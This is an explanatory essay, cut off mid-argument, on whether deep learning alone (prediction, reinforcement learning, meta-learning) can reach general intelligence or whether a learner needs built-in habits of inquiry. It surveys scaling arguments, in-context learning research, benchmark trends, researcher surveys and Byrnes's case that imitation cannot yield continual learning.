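# Can deep learning alone reach general intelligence, or does a learner need built-in habits of inquiry?

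## What the question means

Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks by repeatedly making small adjustments to their weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. General intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills and knowledge across very different domains, including ones nobody prepared the system for. Every leading AI system of 2026 is built with deep learning, but researchers disagree about whether it alone can produce general intelligence. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement is about what "deep learning alone" covers and what would count as general intelligence.

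The strongest systems first learn to reproduce human text, and their developers then train them by trial and reward. Some researchers expect more of this training to be enough for general intelligence. Others think a learner needs something built in. In one version of that view, it needs a small set of habits of inquiry, such as probing whatever surprised it, and could then work out for itself what counts as knowledge, how to test an idea against the world and how to reason analytically. Such a habit is a meta-behaviour, which governs how a learner learns and is not itself knowledge. No canonical text sets out the whole proposal. Different authors hold different parts of it, and the combined version here is a reconstruction.

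### How the machines learn

Deep learning trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its error. A network that reads handwritten digits, for example, takes the brightness of each pixel and passes it through layers of weighted sums to produce ten probabilities, one per digit. Shown a 7, the untrained network might give "7" a probability of 0.1. A formula turns the shortfall into an error, and calculus gives the gradient for each weight, which is how fast the error would rise if that weight grew. The training program then moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 0.2 and a step size of 0.1 becomes 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48. After many such steps, the network can read digits that were not in its training set. Other kinds of training mostly differ in where the error or reward comes from.

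In imitation learning, the network's error is measured against recorded behaviour. The main case is next-word prediction. For example, a network given "the cat sat on the" might assign a probability of 0.2 to "mat", the word the writer used next. The error is usually the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 1.6, and it falls to about 0.7 if the probability rises to 0.5. This calculation doesn't depend on where the cat actually sat, so if the writer had written "moon", the same procedure would have pushed the network towards "moon".

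Reinforcement learning trains a network on the results of its own attempts, so it needs no human solutions. For example, a network makes eight attempts at an algebra problem, and a checker awards 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the rest. If two are correct, the training program makes the steps in those two more likely. If all eight fail, there is no success to reinforce, so it helps a great deal to start from a network that already gets some problems right. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, likewise says in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that a model with better pre-training, the stage of learning from text, later needs fewer mistakes to learn from.

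Meta-learning, or learning how to learn, has a slow outer loop and a fast inner loop. Suppose a network gets fifty pulls on a pair of slot machines, one of which pays more often. The outer loop trains the network over thousands of such pairs, with the better machine on the left or right at random. Always pulling the left one would do no better than chance, so training instead builds into the weights a policy of trying both machines and then favouring the one that has paid more. In the inner loop, the network uses this policy to find the better machine within its fifty pulls, without any change to its weights. Ordinary gradient training has therefore produced a habit of learning, which suggests that a network can acquire habits of inquiry through training.

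### Three readings of "deep learning alone"

The narrowest reading of "deep learning alone" is prediction alone, where a network learns only to predict the next word of human text. A wider reading, gradient training alone, includes any network that learns by gradients, whatever its objective, such as predicting text or video, winning games, earning rewards or learning to learn. The widest reading, networks with tools, also includes what programmers write around the network, such as a calculator, a search procedure or a file for keeping notes.

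The three readings are nested, so if prediction alone is enough, the other two are also enough, but a "no" to prediction alone leaves both of them open. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP that merely scaling up large language models will not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). The systems he wants to build instead are also neural networks that learn by gradients, but they have a different design and predict something different. He is therefore not an opponent of deep learning, although people often quote him as one.

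François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, addresses the wider reading of the question. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes a trained network as a big curve fitted to data and then frozen, which can fill in between the cases it has met but cannot go far beyond them. For example, he says a network would need tens of thousands of trial launches, perhaps millions, to learn to land on the moon, while people can work out the physics and land in one or a few attempts. If he is right, changing the training objective from predicting text to earning rewards will not help much. But he says only that networks cannot compose new programs for new situations "on their own", so his claim does not cover networks that use tools.

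Present systems do more than predict text. In Brockman's account, a model first learns from text, then tries out ideas and learns from its own mistakes, so as trained objects these systems fall under gradient training. As products they usually fall under networks with tools, and the difference can be large. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to infer the goal without instructions in words. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize, the benchmark's maker, uses for every model, and 99.9% with software that kept OpenAI's reasoning state from one request to the next. One can take the 37-point gap as help from outside the network, or say that the standard set-up handicaps a model by discarding that state.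 Either way, an argument that prediction alone must fail no longer applies to the leading systems, even if it is sound.

### What would count as general intelligence

Chollet's own definition, from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), is the one that fits the question best. He distinguishes skill from intelligence, on the ground that enough data or enough hand-coding can buy any amount of skill at a given task. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Stripped of its weights and sums, his formula is an average over a range of tasks of

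skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are what the system brings to the task, experience is what it takes in while learning, and generalisation difficulty is how far the test lies from anything it has practised. Of two programs that play chess equally well, the one that needed fifty games counts as more intelligent than the one that needed fifty million, provided it had no built-in opening book. Priors and experience are both in the denominator, so a language model gains nothing if its training on the web is treated as evolution rather than schooling, as its defenders sometimes propose. Nobody can compute the exact ratio, because it uses a measure of information that has no general algorithm, so researchers use benchmarks such as the ARC series instead.

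Company executives tend instead to judge a system by whether it performs at human level or better on virtually any intellectual task, however it got there. Brockman put himself at "70 to 80% there" by that standard earlier in 2026, and after Astra's release he said that for him personally "we're there", as AGI Society records. Jensen Huang of Nvidia announced that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, had arrived. Neither man defined the term on that occasion. R&D World reports that Huang had earlier defined it as an agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

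LeCun applies a different standard in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, where he says intelligence lies in solving new problems without any prior training. Taken literally, this excludes every adult human, so presumably he means training on problems of that kind. In the same article, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI, though they still can't learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes AGI as a technical term whose meaning has slipped, and Vinyals's remark shows how even a careful person's use of it can shift.

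So Astra may pass on performance, its efficiency is unknown, and whether it passes LeCun's test depends on whether one accepts the ARC environments as new. Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When the question was when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. The two conditions look nearly equivalent, and the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the answers are 56 years apart.

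### Where something innate can sit

In a machine, "innate" means present before the learner's own experience. There are four main places for it:

- The architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, so it never has to learn separately that an edge in the left corner resembles an edge in the right.
- The starting weights. These are usually random, but an outer process can search for weights from which a few steps of learning go a long way.
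- The learning rule, which fixes how experience changes the weights, and how fast.
- The rewards. A designer can build in a reward for novelty, or for improving one's own predictions, and the learner will then seek these out with no prize from outside.

A designer can build either knowledge or a meta-behaviour, such as a habit of inquiry, into a learner. Suppose two robots watch a ball roll behind a screen. The first has a built-in rule that objects go on existing when out of sight. Psychologists who believe in core knowledge think human infants start with something like this. The second has no such rule, but whenever a prediction fails, it looks again, changes one thing and compares. The first robot is right about the ball immediately, while the second may need dozens of trials. If both are then put in a video game that deletes whatever leaves the screen, the built-in rule is false, and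 the first robot has no means of finding that out. The second learns the new regularity the same way it learned the old one.

This example shows why innate habits are appealing, but it understates how much knowledge they require. To "change one thing", the robot must already divide the scene into things, and to be surprised, it must already have been predicting something. The answer to the larger question depends partly on how little knowledge a habit of inquiry can work with, which the robot example cannot settle.

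### The older dispute

Philosophers had this argument about the human mind long before computers existed. John Locke held that all ideas come from sensation or from reflection, the mind's observation of its own workings. David Hume held that our simple ideas are copies of impressions. Immanuel Kant replied that experience is possible only if the mind supplies some of its form, including space, time and the concept of cause.

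Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, gives good reasons not to put deep learning on Locke's side and the proposal about innate habits on Kant's. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, writes cognition as a function f(a, r, k, e) of algorithms, representational formats, innate knowledge and experience, and takes the empiricist to set r and k to zero and a to almost nothing. Buckner answers that hardly any empiricist ever believed this. The philosopher W. V. Quine remarked that even the behaviourists were up to their necks in innate mechanisms, such as needs, senses, biases of attention and reflexes. Empiricists deny innate knowledge. In Marcus's notation, an innate habit of inquiry, or meta-behaviour, belongs under a, not k, so an empiricist of Buckner's moderate kind could accept a fair number of them.

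In the 1950 paper that introduced his imitation game, Alan Turing suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. He thought three things produce an adult mind: its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience. He hoped the initial state would be simple, with "rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets", but he also considered building in a complete system of logical inference, and proposed choosing between the two by experiment. He expected to try one child machine after another, much like the outer loop of meta-learning, and compared the process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

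DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described its 2017 Go program as learning "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. The program learned without human games, but its designers had given it the rules of Go and a hand-written procedure for searching ahead, so claims of this kind need checking. Buckner wants to turn the dispute into a contest between agents with innate abstract knowledge and agents with only general capacities for learning it, to see which do better. The contest would be fair only if researchers declared what they had built into their agents.

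### How researchers divide

Sceptics most often quote a figure from a 2025 panel report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In its survey of 475 people, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. About two thirds of the respondents worked in academia and just over half in North America, according to The Decoder.

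Press coverage often narrowed that doubt to language models. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that the 76% doubt the scaling of large language models, and RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* also describes a majority as doubting language models. In IBM's *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, drew the broader lesson that the field should integrate different approaches rather than only enlarge its models. The survey result is about scaling. Because a researcher who expects a new kind of gradient-trained network to succeed and one who wants built-in rules of inquiry would both answer "unlikely", the 76% does not show that respondents reject gradient training, still less that they favor innate habits.

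The same survey also asked about embodiment, which bears more directly on inquiry. AAAI (2025) reports that 75% of those who answered these questions thought a body, real or simulated, was important for the future of AI research. The panel argued that an agent that only watches typically learns correlations, while one that acts can test and revise its beliefs about causes. However, only 31% of the survey's respondents answered the embodiment questions, and AAAI warns that this group was self-selected.

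In a newer and much smaller poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. In the poll, AGI meant a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it originally trained on.

| Cybernews respondents who think that | Share |
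|---|---|
| AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| current methods might be enough | 26.2% |
| current methods are enough | 19.4% |
| AGI already exists | 22.3% |
| AGI could arrive within two years | 24.3% |
| AGI is impossible | 3.9% |

The 76% and 52% figures come from different questions put to different people, so they don't show that scepticism has collapsed. With 103 answers, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. At most, the answers show that researchers in this sample were split roughly evenly on whether a breakthrough is still missing. AI Impacts had far more respondents, 1,580 after exclusions, but only about 10% of those invited replied, and Portfolio reports that the frontier companies are probably under-represented because they now publish less. The large academic surveys are therefore most likely to miss the people who know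 the strongest systems best, who also have the most money at stake in the answer.

The sceptics do not agree among themselves either. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* divides them into those who blame the architecture of language models and those who blame how developers train them. According to the article, both groups are convinced that evolution gave human minds some basic ingredient of intelligence that training a transformer, the standard language-model design, on text cannot recreate. They have little hard evidence for this so far, and scaling has continued to work. One candidate for the ingredient is a set of innate habits of inquiry.

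## The case that prediction and reinforcement at scale are enough

Researchers who expect scaling to be enough argue that to predict human text well enough, a network must learn the processes that produced it, including the writers' reasoning. They think reinforcement learning can then improve the network beyond the writers' abilities.

### What it takes to predict text

After OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern made this case at length in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture they can enlarge, they need only train ever larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to reduce error on all that data.

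Gwern describes how a program's error falls as it learns to predict text. The error is measured in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A program that guesses at random among the 256 values of a byte needs 8 bits. Once it has learned how often each letter and space occurs, it needs about 5, and once it can spell common words, 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to appear together, so that "Jefferson" makes "Washington" more likely, brings it below 3. At about 2 bits its sentences start to make sense, and somewhat below that they can pass for human writing for a few sentences at a time. People doing the same task get down to about 0.7.

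By then the network's remaining mistakes are largely about the world. For example, a character who was alive is dead ten sentences later, or ice cream melts in the freezer. Such mistakes are rare, so each kind adds very little to the average prediction error. Gwern estimates that always choosing the right pronoun for a named person would reduce that error by less than 0.02 bits per character, and that avoiding slips of plot or physics would reduce it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. But a network that has already mastered spelling and grammar has few other ways to improve, so further progress has to come from modelling causes, objects and people's intentions.

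Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the same argument to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023. He said that to predict the next word well, a network has to understand the reality that led someone to write it, including the writer's thoughts and feelings. He also argued that a network trained to imitate people might surpass them. If asked what a person of great insight would do, a good enough network might extrapolate correctly even if no such person existed. This was a conjecture, and it depends on an ability to go beyond the data that Chollet says trained networks lack.

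Gwern argues that a network won't just memorise its training data if the data are varied enough, because memorising would take too much space. For example, there are 81 million ways to add two four-digit numbers. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so memorising works better at first. As more sums turn up in the training text, the stored table has to grow while the method stays the same size, so eventually the method predicts better and takes up less space.

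Gwern is also good on the reasons for doubt. The argument describes a network that already predicts as well as a person, and it gives no guarantee that training will get there. The world might not contain enough text, or the network might go on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Computer scientists know several algorithms that would solve any problem in principle and would need a computer larger than the universe. What persuaded Gwern was that GPT-3's error fell on schedule, following the formula

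error = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is the computing power spent on training, in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used about 3,640 of these, which gives 1.73. A thousand times more computing gives 1.24, a fall of 28%.

The formula predicts only the error. Gwern asks which new abilities a given fall in error would bring, and answers "I don't know". A sceptical post from the same period, *larger language models may disappoint you*, forecast that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. Two years after GPT-3, Gwern concluded in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the hypothesis had held up. The sceptic's forecast looks badly wrong given the models of 2026, but by then their developers had added a great deal of reinforcement learning, so nobody ran a clean test of prediction alone.

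### The brain as a general learner

Another argument draws on a view of the brain as a universal learning machine. On this view, the brain starts with a learning rule, a reward system, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and it learns all its significant mental procedures from experience. The rival view, popular in evolutionary psychology, is that the mind is a collection of specialised programs that evolved for different purposes, such as recognising faces or dealing with predators. If the first view is right, a general learning algorithm with enough data and computing power has already produced general intelligence once.

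One reason to believe this is that the genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. It holds about 3 billion base pairs, less than a gigabyte of information, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. But genes can specify a type of module and have it repeated many times. Rewiring experiments also support the view. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had rerouted signals from the eyes of ferrets into the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The tissue developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex and came to support vision, though not quite as well as normal visual cortex does. Similarly, some blind people who navigate by echoes process them largely in the part of the cortex that normally handles sight.

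This is good evidence that much of the cortex can learn whatever its inputs require. It is weaker evidence about deep learning, because the universal learning machine still has a good deal built in. In Patel's November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever gives the example of a man who lost his emotions to brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that evolution hard-coded emotions into the human sense of whether things are going well. He also observes that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a language model and knows less, but understands what they know more deeply. So the brain may be a general learner and still learn much better than any network trained on text.

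### Learning that nobody programmed

GPT-3 supplied the most striking evidence for the scaling hypothesis. Given a few examples of a task in its input, it could often do the next one without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. According to *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019*, the key hypothesis behind the model was that language is so diverse that predicting it well already requires adaptation.

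In meta-learning terms, ordinary training on text is the outer loop. Suppose one web page lists English words with their French equivalents, another lists countries with their capitals, and a third has a column of sums. Each page has its own rule, and the network has to predict the later lines from the earlier ones. Learning every possible rule separately would take too much of the network's capacity, so gradient descent favours a general procedure for inferring the rule from the page. This procedure, which OpenAI's programmers did not write, is the inner loop. It also runs when a user types in three examples of a new rule.

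Gwern quotes the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, who saw something similar in reinforcement learning. In his experience, if a system has a memory, rewards shape how it uses that memory, and it trains on a series of related tasks, meta-learning will appear whether or not anyone wants it.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) describes one way a transformer with fixed weights could learn from examples in its input. For example, the task might be to find the number w in the rule y = w × x. The input contains two examples, (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 2, y = 4), followed by x = 3, and the transformer has to predict y. The right answer is 6, because w is 2.

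An ordinary learning program would start with w = 0 and take a gradient step. For N examples and step size η, the change in w is

Δw = (η/N) × the sum of (y − w × x) × x.

With w = 0, the sum is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. With a step size of 0.2 and two examples, Δw = 0.1 × 10 = 1. The new w is 1, and the prediction for x = 3 is 3, halfway to the right answer.

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each position in the input draw on the others. Every example offers a key and a value, and the question supplies a query. The layer multiplies each key by the query to see how well they match, then adds up the values in proportion. Let the keys be the x's, the values the y's and the query 3. The layer computes

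2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3) = 30,

and a fixed weight of 0.1 turns this into 3, the same prediction as before. The two calculations contain the same multiplications in a different order. No weight has changed, yet the output is what a program would give after one step of learning. A second layer can take a second step, which moves w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

Von Oswald and colleagues then tested whether training produces this arrangement on its own. They trained a single attention layer only to predict accurately on a stream of regression tasks, each with ten-dimensional inputs and a newly drawn rule. The trained layer performed identically to one step of gradient descent with a good step size, and its weights matched their hand-constructed ones, up to a harmless rescaling. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the shape of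 the data. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that, on data of this kind, a single such layer can do no better than one gradient step.

The result is elegant, but the system was very small. Its layers left out the softmax, the operation that real transformers use to turn matches into proportions, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of what happens in language models.

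### What later work changed

There is evidence against the general claim that language models learn in context by gradient descent. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested LLaMa-7B, a model trained on natural text. They found that learning from examples in the input changed the model's outputs differently from taking gradient steps on the same examples, so they called the equivalence an open hypothesis.

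*Learning without training*, by Dherin, Munn and colleagues at Google Research (2025), proves that for a standard transformer block, reading some context has exactly the same effect on the output as removing the context and making a small, simple change to the weights of the next layer. In one dimension, the proof is school algebra. Suppose attention passes 2 to the next layer without the context and 2.5 with it, and that layer multiplies by 3. The result with the context is 7.5. Without the context, a weight of 3.75 would give the same result, so the context is equivalent to adding 0.75 to the weight. But any change of input can be described this way. The equivalence holds even for a network with random weights, and Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance to gradient descent is partly a matter of algebra. Whether the implicit update amounts to useful learning depends on what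 training put into the weights.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied when a network learns a general procedure. They trained small transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of K hidden tables, which gave the chances of one symbol following another. When K was small, the network memorised the tables and learned to recognise which one a sequence came from, so it failed on new tables. When K was large enough, it switched abruptly to looking back at what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, a method that works for any table. At intermediate values of K, the network first found the general method and then, with more training, abandoned it for memorising.

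This supports Gwern's argument about addition, since variety pushed the network towards a general method. It is also a reason for caution about demonstrations with language models. A model that does well after three examples may have inferred a new rule, or it may have identified one of millions of rules it had already learned, and the outputs can look alike.

Large models probably use several mechanisms to learn from a few examples. According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), Yin and Steinhardt found that larger models do this mainly through attention heads that encode the task compactly, and less through heads that match and copy. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) suggests that depth allows a much richer class of procedures than copying or gradient descent. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, still lists how this learning works as an open question.

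How much models can learn in context is also in doubt. *CL-bench* (2026) tests models on 1,899 tasks that require new knowledge from the accompanying material. The best model in the first evaluation, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Stronger models have come out since, so the score is weak evidence of the present limit, but it shows that in-context learning was far from solved five years after GPT-3.

### What reinforcement learning adds

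On tasks that can be checked, such as maths problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests, developers can reward a model for being right, even if no human ever solved the problem that way. These rewards can make the model more likely to use methods that appear nowhere in its training text, so current systems are not pure imitators. The clearest precedent is DeepMind's Go program that taught itself to play at a superhuman level.

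In the 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever describes how reinforcement learning usually works. The model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps towards a solution, a grader scores the result, and training uses that score to adjust every step. The model learns nothing from a long attempt until it ends, whereas a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that the last move was bad. Sutskever expects developers to train networks that make such judgements midway, which would save computing, though he thinks the slower method could eventually reach the same results.

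Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing. Sutskever had heard that some companies were already using more computing for it than for pre-training. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, plot computing on a logarithmic scale, and scores rose half as steeply with extra reinforcement learning as with extra computing at the time of answering. An improvement that takes a hundredfold increase in thinking time would therefore take roughly a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning.

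Reinforcement learning also needs a way to grade the learner's attempts. Mathematics and programming have good ways to do this, but it may take years to tell whether a research plan or a business decision was good. Proponents are betting that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that are harder to check.

### The record

AI systems have improved very fast on general benchmarks. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a mathematics test from Epoch AI, a research institute. Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index.

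| Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released March 2023) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated March 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, best score | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A March 2026 correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

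Each measure has limits. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the trend has now passed that point. The FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) followed an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch has since declared the tier saturated. The index has no natural unit, so a rise from 125.8 to 167 does not mean that models are a third more intelligent.

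All three also favour tidy tasks with a definite result. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts so far to measure it are rather odd: simulated vending machines, a "village" of AI agents that organises events, and a real café and shop run by AI.

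### From scores to general intelligence

A rising score shows growing skill, but on Chollet's definition, skill is weaker evidence of intelligence when it took a lot of practice to acquire. Sutskever came to share a similar worry. In the 2025 interview he compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agree that the second will have the better career. Sutskever says today's models are like the first student, but even more so, because their developers collect every competition problem there is and then generate more.

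He also suspects that developers draw on the benchmarks when designing training tasks because they want good results on release day. That might explain how a model can excel on hard tests yet introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He said models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he no longer believed that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His view had changed less than it seemed. In 2023 he already thought AGI would likely take a somewhat different form, and The Decoder reports that he later clarified that scaling would keep improving models without stalling, though something important would still be missing.

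In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel says he thinks AI has seen limited use outside programming because the models lack the necessary abilities. People often blame firms for adopting new technology slowly, an explanation he calls "cope". He still expects AGI within a decade or two.

Proponents have a fair answer to the charge that models succeed only through practice. Critics used to say that only true generalisation and reasoning could handle the endless variety of rare cases in language or driving. Gwern replies that, if so, a model that handles them must have learned to generalise and reason. This argument works only for cases that are new to the model, which is hard to establish when the training data include most of the web and many practice problems. Unfamiliar environments, such as those of ARC-AGI-3, are therefore a better test than any exam.

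Their other answer concerns the burden of proof. Scott Alexander's May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, responds to people who dismiss the trend because every exponential eventually flattens. Alexander agrees that this one will, but argues that it need not start flattening when someone predicts it. Early in 2026, a Wharton team fitted curves to METR's data and forecast a slowdown, but the next model released exceeded the forecast.

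Alexander recommends Lindy's Law for a process that nobody understands. This is the rule of thumb that the process will last about as long again as it already has. In the simplest version, something that has gone on for t years has a chance of x ÷ (t + x) of ending within the next x years. He dates the scaling era from 2019, so t is 7, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2 ÷ 9, or 22%. He says sceptics should either produce a better model of AI progress or explain why they don't start from this one. Lindy's Law is a reasonable default for estimating how long the trend will last, but it does not show how high the scores must go before they amount to general intelligence, or whether they measure it at all.

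### If a new paradigm is needed after all

In another 2026 post, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander grants for the sake of argument the sceptics' main premise, that language models can never become AGI and some new paradigm is necessary. He thinks many people are wrong to conclude from this that AGI must be far away.

He argues that the answer depends on how new the paradigm has to be. He arranges the history of AI as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017, and asks where the branch leading to AGI will split off. AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with language models, which are a recent branch.

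He then applies Lindy's Law to the gaps. The transformer is nine years old, so the next advance of that size should come in about nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. An advance as large as deep learning, which is now sixteen years old, has a 25% chance of coming within about five years. Believers in language models give roughly the same dates for AGI.

Alexander answers two possible objections. The first is that the easy discoveries are gone. He replies that the number of researchers has grown enormously, which keeps the pace of discovery about constant in most fields. The second is that a new paradigm would need years to mature, as the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. He replies that most of that time went into scaling up, and the computers needed for that now exist.

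Finally, he argues that companies won't risk a new paradigm while more computing power still produces results under the old one. If scaling ever stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, after which progress will resume from where it stopped. He therefore thinks extrapolating the current trend is the best forecast, even if language models are a dead end.

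The weak step in Alexander's argument is the choice of branch. If the missing piece is as fundamental as the neural network, which is about seventy years old, the same formula puts the 25% mark some 23 years away. Steven Byrnes argues that one cannot turn an imitation learner into a continual learner. If he is right, the split lies further back than a new kind of language model. An advance as exciting as the transformer might also not be the one AGI requires, and AGI might require several. Alexander's argument is about dates, and it would be just as sound if the advance that solved the problem were a learner with innate habits of inquiry.

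## The case that copying cannot produce a learner

Language models stop learning when their training ends. Their weights then stay fixed, and whatever they pick up in a conversation is usually lost when it ends. In March 2026 Steven Byrnes argued that imitation learning cannot fix this, because copying a learner's behaviour does not give a network the learner's ability to learn. Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, studies the brain's learning algorithms and AI safety. Richard Sutton, Alison Gopnik and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen have reached related conclusions through different arguments, though they disagree about what is missing.

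### Continual learning as a problem

Continual learning is lasting growth in knowledge and skill throughout a system's working life. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that most current AI systems don't have it built in. For example, a language model normally doesn't retain what you explain to it from one day to the next.

The classic obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Suppose two tasks share a single weight, and task A works best when the weight is 2 and task B when it is −1. Training on A moves the weight to 2. Training on B then moves it to −1, and the network can no longer do A. Real networks have billions of weights and more room for compromise, but training tends to reach a compromise only if examples of A keep appearing while the network learns B. Researchers have mainly studied this with classifiers that must learn new categories without losing the old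 ones. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) argues that this focus has narrowed the field, since the methods often fail on other problems, such as robotics.

Byrnes instead objects that people who discuss language models treat continual learning as a matter of not losing track of information, so they propose better notes or a longer context window, which is the stretch of text a model can take in at once. To him, a real continual learner acquires new ways of thinking about the world, keeps building on what it learned before, and works out things that nobody around it has demonstrated. He argues that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of the 35-year-old expert she might become, and that no context window would turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

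This is a much stricter standard than the usual one. A system could learn continually in the ordinary sense even if it learned slowly and generalised badly. When Byrnes denies that language models can learn continually, he is also making a claim about how well they understand new material, and he needs separate evidence for that claim.

### Watching a learner improve

His main example is the Deep Q network, a program of 2013 that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. For each possible move, the network estimates how many points will follow. After making a move, it compares that estimate with a better-informed one:

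target = points just scored + γ × (best estimate from the new screen),

where γ is a little below 1, so that points count for less the later they come. Suppose the network expected 2.0 points from moving left. It moves left, breaks a brick for 1 point, and now expects 1.5 more at best. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485. The old estimate was 0.485 too low, and a gradient step changes the weights to raise it. This is temporal-difference learning. The program also stores its past moves and trains on random samples of them, so that the latest stretch of play doesn't dominate. The network starts with random weights and becomes a good player without ever seeing one.

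A transformer could be trained to predict each move the Deep Q network makes over its first million iterations, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. If the transformer's weights were then frozen and it played on, it might closely copy how the Deep Q network played during those iterations. But the real Deep Q network would keep improving over the next ten million moves, and might find strategies it had never used before. Byrnes says the transformer would not improve in this way.

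His reasoning goes like this:

1. The Deep Q network improves because a program keeps changing its weights.
2. The imitator's weights no longer change. As it plays, only its activations vary, which are the numbers it computes from the moves in its context window.
3. To keep improving in the same way, it would have to work out from those moves what the Deep Q network's weights would be after each further update, and which move they would then produce.
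4. A fixed network would therefore have to run another network inside its activations, with a different architecture and its own learning rule, for millions of steps that build on one another.
5. The only practical way to find out what millions of steps of a large learning algorithm produce is to run that algorithm. Anyone who does so is no longer relying on imitation.

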